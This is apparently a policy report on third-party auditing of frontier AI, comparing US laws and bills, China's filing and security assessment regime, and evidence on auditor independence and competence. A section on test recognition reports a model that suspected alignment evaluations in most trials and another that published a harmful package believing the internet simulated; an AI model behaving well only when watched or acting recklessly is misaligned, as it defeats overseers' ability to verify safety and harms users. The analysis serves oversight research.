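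Advocates often compare AI auditors to financial ones, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* does. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, uses the same comparison to criticise the FRONTIER Act. He considers the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The bill requires companies and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but it does not list the records that staff must create as they work. An auditor cannot reconstruct a decision months later if nobody wrote down the reasons. The Under Secretary could correct this by adding such records to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

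### The White House accord

The White House also has a voluntary accord with AI companies, dated September 29, 2026. It has deadlines in December, including one for companies to hire an external auditor by December 31, a year before the Illinois duty begins.

A company could meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on the last day, before the auditor had reviewed any documents. The commitment to hire an auditor does not settle which standard the auditor should apply, which models and records the auditor may examine, whether anyone outside the company will see the result, or what should happen if the auditor finds a serious fault. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would risk its reputation and its relations with the government, but not a statutory fine.

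Companies could fill these gaps by writing the Illinois terms on independence, reporting and publication into their contracts. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, and an audit under the accord could be that trial.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Who is covered | What outsiders judge | Who judges | How often | Possible consequence |
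|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (law) | Developers with a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the framework and transparency duties | Auditor hired by the developer | Yearly from 2028 | Published report, and fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| California SB 53 (law) | Same thresholds for large developers | Nothing | Nobody | Never | Civil penalties for breaking its other duties |
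| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Auditors and IVOs, and developers that choose to hire them | AI risks or compliance with state law | Registered auditor or designated IVO | Whenever a developer asks | Evidence in a lawsuit, or loss of status for a bad IVO |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Frontier developers | Nothing | Nobody | Never | None based on an audit |
| Virginia study law | No developers | Nothing yet | Nobody | Never | None for developers |
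| California AB 1 (bill) | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | The developer's handling of catastrophic risk | Evaluators assigned by the state | Continuously, since they are embedded | State emergency orders after a critical incident |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Auditor hired by the developer | Yearly | Published report, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
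| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Whether safeguards keep catastrophic risk below expected benefits | Licensed IVO hired by the developer | At least every six months | Published report, fines for obstruction, and referral for an emergency order |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Participating companies | Not settled by the hiring commitment | External auditor hired by the company | One hiring deadline, December 31, 2026 | No statutory penalty |

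The thresholds would cover different companies. A start-up that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, earns $300 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI would not need the Illinois audit, because its revenue is too low, but it would need the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit. An established software company that used as much computation to train a model, earns $600 million a year and spends $250 million a year on AI would need the Illinois audit but not the FRONTIER Act's, because it would spend only $750 million over 36 months. AB 1 would cover both companies if most of that spending went on frontier research and development. Its spending test seems the most sensible of the three, since a company can build a dangerous model long before it earns much money.

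## How does China combine user registration with security assessment?

China already applies versions of both measures to generative AI services open to the public. Providers must verify users' real identities. Most must also assess their service's safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. No single law contains these duties. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* describes a patchwork of sectoral rules, technical standards and operational requirements, and notes that China entered 2026 without a general AI law.

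### How providers identify users

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires phone companies, messaging services and sites where people publish information to collect their users' real identities. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) extended this requirement to AI in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that creates or alters text, images, sound or video, and it includes question-and-answer chatbots. A provider can verify a person through a mobile number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service. It can verify an organisation through the unified social credit code, the number on a Chinese business licence. Providers may not let unverified users publish information through the service.

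Providers usually verify a user's identity through a phone number, because Chinese phone companies check an identity document before they sell a SIM card. A student in Chengdu who signs up for a chatbot enters her number and the code she receives by text message. The chatbot company never sees her identity card, so thieves can't steal a scan of it from the company, but the police can trace the account to her through the phone company.

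The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. The measures also forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information.

The identity check, the monitoring and the reports resemble those used by banks. However, the Chinese rules do not require a provider to ask what a customer plans to do, rate the customer's risk or identify the owners behind a company. Suppose a security firm in Hangzhou, like the Denver firm, wants a model to write working attacks on hospital software. Its social credit code would show that the firm exists, but not that any hospital had hired it. The firm would go through much the same check as the student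 who wants help with a poem.

Universal registration is more useful against offenders who act on impulse. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate has probably used his own or a parent's phone number to register. The deep synthesis provisions also require services to prompt users to notify anyone whose face or voice they edit and obtain that person's consent, but a prompt won't stop a user who intends to humiliate someone.

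### Which services must register

The interim measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would therefore not cover a company testing an unreleased model on its own computers, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face attack.

The duty to assess and file applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) describes two procedures in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A service normally completes a national filing with the CAC, but an application that directly calls an already filed model only needs to register with the local internet office. For example, a Suzhou start-up that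 builds a homework tutor on another company's filed model would register locally. In both cases, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number where users can see them.

A filing can be tied to particular uses. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other bodies to take technical measures against it, which may include blocking it.

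### Test questions and pass marks

The national standard for the assessment is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support filing and registration, so a provider has good reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the companies that helped draft it.

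The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

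The provider prepares a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It should update the keywords every week and the questions every month. The assessor then draws random samples and compares the results with these marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
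|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
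| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The limit on refusals stops a provider from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, heroic martyrs, gender and health. A model that refuses too many questions like "How does China choose its leaders?" will fail, but an answer that an assessor thinks harms the national image will also count against it in the content test.

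The 90 percent mark allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. It applies to the model's direct output, before any separate filter, so users may see fewer bad answers than the test records. A bigger weakness is that the mark averages very different risks. The question bank needs only 20 questions about endangering someone's physical or mental health. If it has 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of those. The model could answer all ten dangerously and still score 99 percent.

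Providers also write their own test questions. The standard suggests, as one training method, improving the model with a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. It doesn't clearly require a separate, unseen set for the assessment, so a high score may partly reflect training on the same questions.

### Who assesses, and what the regulator decides

The standard is written for providers, and regulators and outside evaluation bodies can use it as a reference. Under the deep synthesis provisions, a company offering tools that edit faces or voices, or that might affect national security, can do the security assessment itself or hire a professional body. The state doesn't require an independent certifier like the EU's notified bodies.

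The provider applies through its local internet office. The application typically includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the keyword list and the test questions. Officials can also require the provider to explain its training data, models and algorithms, and to give technical help with an inspection.

The CAC then decides whether the service has completed its filing. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially large ones or those that generate illegal content, so filing is more than notifying the regulator. App stores must also check that a service complies before they list it. In effect, China combines self-assessment with government approval, whereas a company that assesses its own hiring tool under the EU's AI Act can sell it without official approval.

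The CAC's notice of November 2026 reports how many services completed the process but omits their scores and the number of applicants that failed or withdrew. A user who finds the filing number at the bottom of an app can therefore tell that the service passed, but not whether it scored 90 or 99 percent.

### Growth and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 national filings and 435 local registrations by the end of 2025. By October 31, 2026, the CAC had recorded 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. In September and October, 133 services filed and 224 applications registered, a combined rate of almost six a day.

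The CAC and its local offices also look for services that skip the process. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two cases. A company in Sichuan ran a chatbot and image generator inside WeChat without labelling its output or meeting the assessment rules, and the regulator had it taken offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites as an "API relay station", passing users' questions to several companies' models without an assessment. The local office gave it a warning and ordered it to correct the fault and discipline those responsible. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, singles out the relay case as one companies should study. The CAC's stated concern was unsafe content, not hidden customers, but the case shows that a registration duty can also apply to the resellers that make customer checks so difficult elsewhere.

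A wider campaign against AI misuse began in April 2026. *1.4万余款AI产品、2.6万余个账号被处置！网信办出手了* (Cui, 2026) reports that the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, in the first phase. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that they had removed another 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Their targets included false information, impersonation and content harmful to minors. Without an estimate of how much misuse there was, these totals can't show whether it fell.

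Police inspections offer a better test of registration, because the police visited services that had already registered. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published in December. The police found faults in how more than 60 percent of the companies they visited obtained, labelled or used training data. Over 200 services had not implemented the country's cybersecurity protection scheme. *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту* (Syzov, 2026) reports that one leading developer had failed to supervise the qualifications and training of its outsourced data labellers. The bureau didn't say how many companies it had inspected or how it chose them, so the 60 percent figure may not be typical. Still, many companies evidently passed through registration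 with faults or developed them afterwards.

The rules have also expanded. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry visible or embedded labels. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes three further developments in July 2026, on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. Chambers reports that AI companions must undergo a security assessment when they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. Some major platforms suspended their role-play characters while they reviewed the new requirements, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

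### A safety tool or a form of censorship?

The legal scholar Mimi Zou treats the system mainly as risk regulation. Zou writes in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the interim measures aim to reduce the risks of public services, particularly those concerning "information content safety and security". DPEX Network, a group for data-protection professionals, is more critical of this focus on content. In *China's AI Regulation Shift*, it lists "censored AI datasets" among the system's effects and complains that companies must pay people to scrub their data to fit China's political ideologies.

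The text of the standard supports both descriptions. Its rules on privacy, discrimination and terrorism would be familiar in many countries, but a critic of the government could hardly accept "harming the national image" as a safety risk. The political category also gets the most attention. The keyword library must have at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other 14 risks have no minimum, so a provider can pass with no keywords for invasions of privacy, for example.

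The criteria are much less useful for judging the risk of severe misuse. The standard doesn't test how far a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network, and it doesn't require weeks of testing by skilled attackers trying to defeat the safeguards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, notes that it mainly addresses accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. The center also doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

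The focus may be widening. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have started building a benchmark that addresses data leaks and false answers. The police bureau likewise said that AI security now goes beyond content moderation to include controls on users' inputs, models' outputs and access to data.

Other governments could copy parts of the system without its political criteria. A lighter procedure for applications built on a registered model would spare small firms from repeating the whole assessment, and the limit on needless refusals would discourage providers from making a model so cautious that it is useless. But marking 1,000 answers costs little, and China's experience doesn't show that a country could examine as many services for dangerous capabilities. AVERI estimates that its most limited audit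 would cost at least $300,000. At that price, auditing all 1,245 filed services once would cost about $374 million, so a government would have to reserve such audits for the few most capable models.

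## Can outside assessors be independent, competent and right?

A developer that chooses and pays its own assessor has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and the assessor has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be rehired. Without either of them lying, the developer can pick the assessor that proposes the narrowest scope, and the assessor can leave out a finding it isn't sure about. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result of an audit, but a developer can still hire a different assessor the following year.

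The need for access creates a similar pressure, since even a non-profit that takes no money from developers may need their permission to examine unreleased models. The industry's Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", so the developer largely decides who gets access and when. Some assessors depend less on developers than others. In a discussion connected with *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a writer from Redwood Research said that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Losing them would be far more serious for an organisation that only assesses unreleased models.

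### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private audit firms, which were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

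Audit teams already had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Yet auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (then about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

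In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new auditing system on 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
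| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 percent of readings without warning |

The engineers usually made these back-checks within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received the highest fee and the least accurate quarter received the lowest.

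Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. There, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often only just within it. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work.

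The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so honest reports posed the greatest risk to those plants.

Because the researchers introduced all the changes as one package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another, because a plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would gain business from a reputation for leniency if plants still chose them. The old system's rotation rule and threat of decertification had clearly not been enough.

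Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries. AI differs in at least one important way, because an engineer can repeat a measurement of sulphur dioxide but no instrument can measure whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Back-checks therefore suit compliance audits and repeatable tests much better than adequacy assessments.

The 20 percent rate also worked partly because auditors had many readings to falsify. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, the chance of escaping detection is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent. At the same rate, an auditor of AI developers that falsifies its only report of the year has an 80 percent chance of escaping. With so few large developers, a regulator would have to recheck part of nearly every audit.

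### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. PIP's staff used the warning to hide the industrial silicone and its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland did not examine PIP's business records or test the implants.

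French government inspectors found the unapproved silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job had been to review the manufacturer's procedures and design documents. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice partly agreed, holding that the law at the time did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless it had evidence that a device might not comply. But in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The women had waited more than ten years for that ruling, so liability did little to make the certifier more careful at the time.

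The European Commission tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013 and recommended unannounced audits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires these audits at least once every five years for many devices. It also requires notified bodies to test samples. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from the Commission and other member states also help assess the notified bodies themselves.

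The reforms made a fraud like PIP's harder to hide, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, so the commercial incentive remains. An AI developer that knew when an auditor would arrive could likewise tidy its logs beforehand.

### Remedies, and the laws that use them

Lawmakers writing rules for AI have mostly adopted the remedies that leave the developer's choice of assessor alone.

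| Remedy | What it would improve | Main weakness for AI | Use in AI laws and bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers can't shop for a lenient assessor | Few assessors can do each kind of work | No law; California's AB 1 would have the state choose evaluators, though not necessarily at random |
| Pooled funding | No single client pays the assessor | The people who run the pool may favour its contributors | No law |
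| Government licensing | Incompetent or conflicted assessors lose the right to work | Licensed assessors can still compete by being lenient | EU notified bodies for some high-risk systems; California's voluntary status for IVOs; the FRONTIER Act for the largest developers |
| Rotation | The assessor has less time to grow close to the client | A new assessor must learn a complicated company from scratch | Not among the main rules of the American AI laws and bills |
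| Back-checks | False reports become riskier | Nobody can remeasure a judgement | No random programme; the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself |
| Liability for false reports | The assessor pays for carelessness or fraud | Courts are slow, and small assessors could not bear a large claim | The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from most lawsuits |
| Government testing | The tester has no client to please | Governments lack staff and may have political motives | Available to the EU's AI Office for enforcement; mostly voluntary in the United States |

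Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common AI Assessment Fund. The leading developers would pay for most of it, perhaps in proportion to their spending on general-purpose AI, and the Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money. This would be steadier than the charitable funding on which much of this work now relies. But if the Forum also chose the assessors, the companies under review would still be choosing their own reviewers, as a group. The Gujarat pool avoided this problem because the people who ran it did not own the plants.

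The nearest AI equivalent of the Gujarat package would be a state agency that collects a fee from each large developer, assigns an assessor from a licensed list and has a second team repeat some of the work. AB 1 contains the most important part, because developers would no longer appoint their own evaluators. PIP's certifier was licensed, so a licence alone is a weaker safeguard.

Researchers who work without the developer's invitation provide another check. Software companies have long offered legal protection and rewards to outsiders who report security flaws, but Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* points out that general-purpose AI lacks comparable arrangements. A law could protect researchers who test public models in good faith. These researchers would not see internal records, but a developer could not prevent an embarrassing test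 by declining to hire them.

### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write their own independence rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard includes a question on whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have just left the company, have recently advised it or hope to join it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

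Bak-Coleman gives the example of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the discussions on its own disclosures page, which Bak-Coleman cites, but a reader who relied only on the answer about employment would have missed the conflict. A developer can offer an evaluator a job worth far more than the audit fee, and a ban on payments to the evaluator's employer does not prevent this.

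A different conflict arises when a competitor owns part of the assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work on that basis. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, an assessor partly owned by a rival may have a reason to be too harsh, and OpenAI could reasonably worry about its secrets.

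The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for more than disclosure. Its signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. The White House accord of September 2026 is much looser. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it calls for independent assessments without defining independence or saying who qualifies. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could apparently then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave that gap.

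### Who can do the work?

An AI assessor needs people who can attack a model's safeguards and people who can trace a decision through a company's records. Desai notes that neither skill automatically qualifies a person to assess the whole system. An accounting firm may know how to check a sample of approvals but not how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, while machine-learning researchers may never have audited a company.

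*Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, described a shortage of qualified people and argued for training and accreditation. Demand has since grown. OpenAI's agreements in November involved four assessors, and one model may need several because they specialise in different dangers. Assigning assessors by lottery, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, means little if the pool is small. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the experiment than were needed, but there might be only two organisations that understand biological weapons.

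The people with the most relevant experience also tend to come from the developers, and experts often move between organisations. Of the people listed in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's frontier law, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California agency that receives incident reports. A four-year ban on assessing any AI company after working for one would remove many of the best candidates. A more practical rule would bar people from assessing a former employer for a few years and require them to disclose any other AI companies they have worked for.

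Governments have started to address the shortage but have not settled what competence means. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses ways to support a market of good assessors. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. In California, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on embedded evaluators and what counts as an adequate audit, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

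Even a competent assessor can learn little through a public API, but deeper access makes the assessor a target for theft. A thief who could not break into the developer's systems might steal the model's weights from an assessor with weaker security. The assessor's files might also contain working jailbreaks, model answers with dangerous biological information, and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Assessors who hold such material need vetted staff, isolated computers and strict limits on who can copy files. They also need safe test environments, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests showed.

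The assessor can avoid holding the weights by working on the developer's machines, but the developer then controls the equipment and may be able to watch which files the assessor opens. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the weights on the developer's premises and the assessor's questions, notes and conclusions elsewhere.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

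Given that figure, good behaviour during a test no longer distinguishes a safe model from one that is safe only when tested. The figure does not show that the model behaves badly outside tests, because its output might mention the possibility of a test without its behaviour changing.

Suppose an assessor gives an AI agent 300 opportunities to switch off its own monitoring, and it never does. Under the 3/n rule, the assessor could report with 95 percent confidence that the agent would do so in fewer than 1 percent of such cases. Now assume the worst, that the agent always behaves well when its reasoning mentions a possible test, and that this happens in 96 percent of trials. Only 12 trials then carry any information about its conduct in ordinary use. The upper bound becomes

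1 − 0.05<sup>1/12</sup> ≈ 0.22

so the assessor can rule out only rates above 22 percent. It would take 7,500 trials to obtain 300 in which the agent did not suspect a test. Even those might mislead, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

A model may also look worse in a test than in normal work if it acts recklessly because it believes nothing is real. Such a model may do real damage when it mistakes normal work for a test. In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package after concluding that the real internet was simulated.

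A certificate based on such tests should therefore report how often the model appeared to recognise them, and should cover only the conditions the assessor tried. The assessor can look for better evidence in records of real use, where the model is less likely to behave as if it were being tested, or in the model's internal activity. Compliance audits suffer less from this problem than assessments of a model's conduct, because findings such as whether the head of safety signed a release on time do not depend on whether the model recognised a test.

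Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside verification is valuable but doubts that auditors yet have enough to audit, and worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the published tests. These problems are a good reason to be wary of a general certificate of safety, but a weaker objection to letting outsiders see the evidence, since researchers will need it to develop better methods.

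### What outside assessments have changed

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for signs that anyone acts on outside assessors' findings. They extracted 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk.

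For 154 of the 179 (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Some policy uptake followed 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the repair without mentioning the outsider, would count as not responding. The study therefore doesn't show that companies ignored 86 percent of the findings, only that the public usually can't tell whether they did. A duty to answer each serious finding in writing, like the two-week deadline in the FRONTIER Act, would help and take little effort.

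Some reviews have had visible effects. After METR reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in 2026, OpenAI said that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Expecting an outside review can also make a company search its own records more carefully. Anthropic discovered its fourth security incident while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR had written anything.

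The fastest change of 2026 came after Amazon found a way past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic trained a new filter within three weeks, under threat of government penalties. Similarly, plants in Gujarat presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on auditors' reports.

### False confidence and the advantage of size

Customers may read more into a certificate than the assessor meant. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warns that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. Desai makes a similar point, that a hospital might take a favourable report with a narrow scope as an endorsement of the whole system.

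The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says that under a badly designed scheme, assessors might miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A frontier AI law that covers only catastrophes could also be too narrow to help people whom a chatbot defrauds or humiliates.

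Supporters can answer that customers already rely on the developer's own announcements. Center for Democracy and Technology staff accept that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise the developer lacks. Even a limited audit can therefore improve on self-assessment. Regulators could also require developers who advertise a pass to state its scope, date and model version.

Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that certified auditors, methods and standards did not yet exist. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this argument weak because companies have until 2028 to prepare, the law may encourage auditors to develop the missing methods, and auditors need only check a developer against its own framework. The first two reasons depend on whether enough people enter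 the field in time. The third fails if the framework is vague, and the center admits that several are.

Whether audit requirements favour large firms over small rivals depends on who has to buy the audit. AVERI's cheapest level of audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000. That is about 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million. It would be 6 to 12 percent for a start-up earning $5 million, but Illinois does not require that start-up to have an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsement of the Illinois bill is therefore poor evidence that they wanted to burden small rivals.

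Small firms could still suffer if hospitals and banks demanded the same certificate from every AI supplier. Desai, whose company would sell some of those certificates, also warns against pricing smaller developers out. A start-up that builds on another company's model should be able to rely on the audit of that model and pay only to have its own additions examined.
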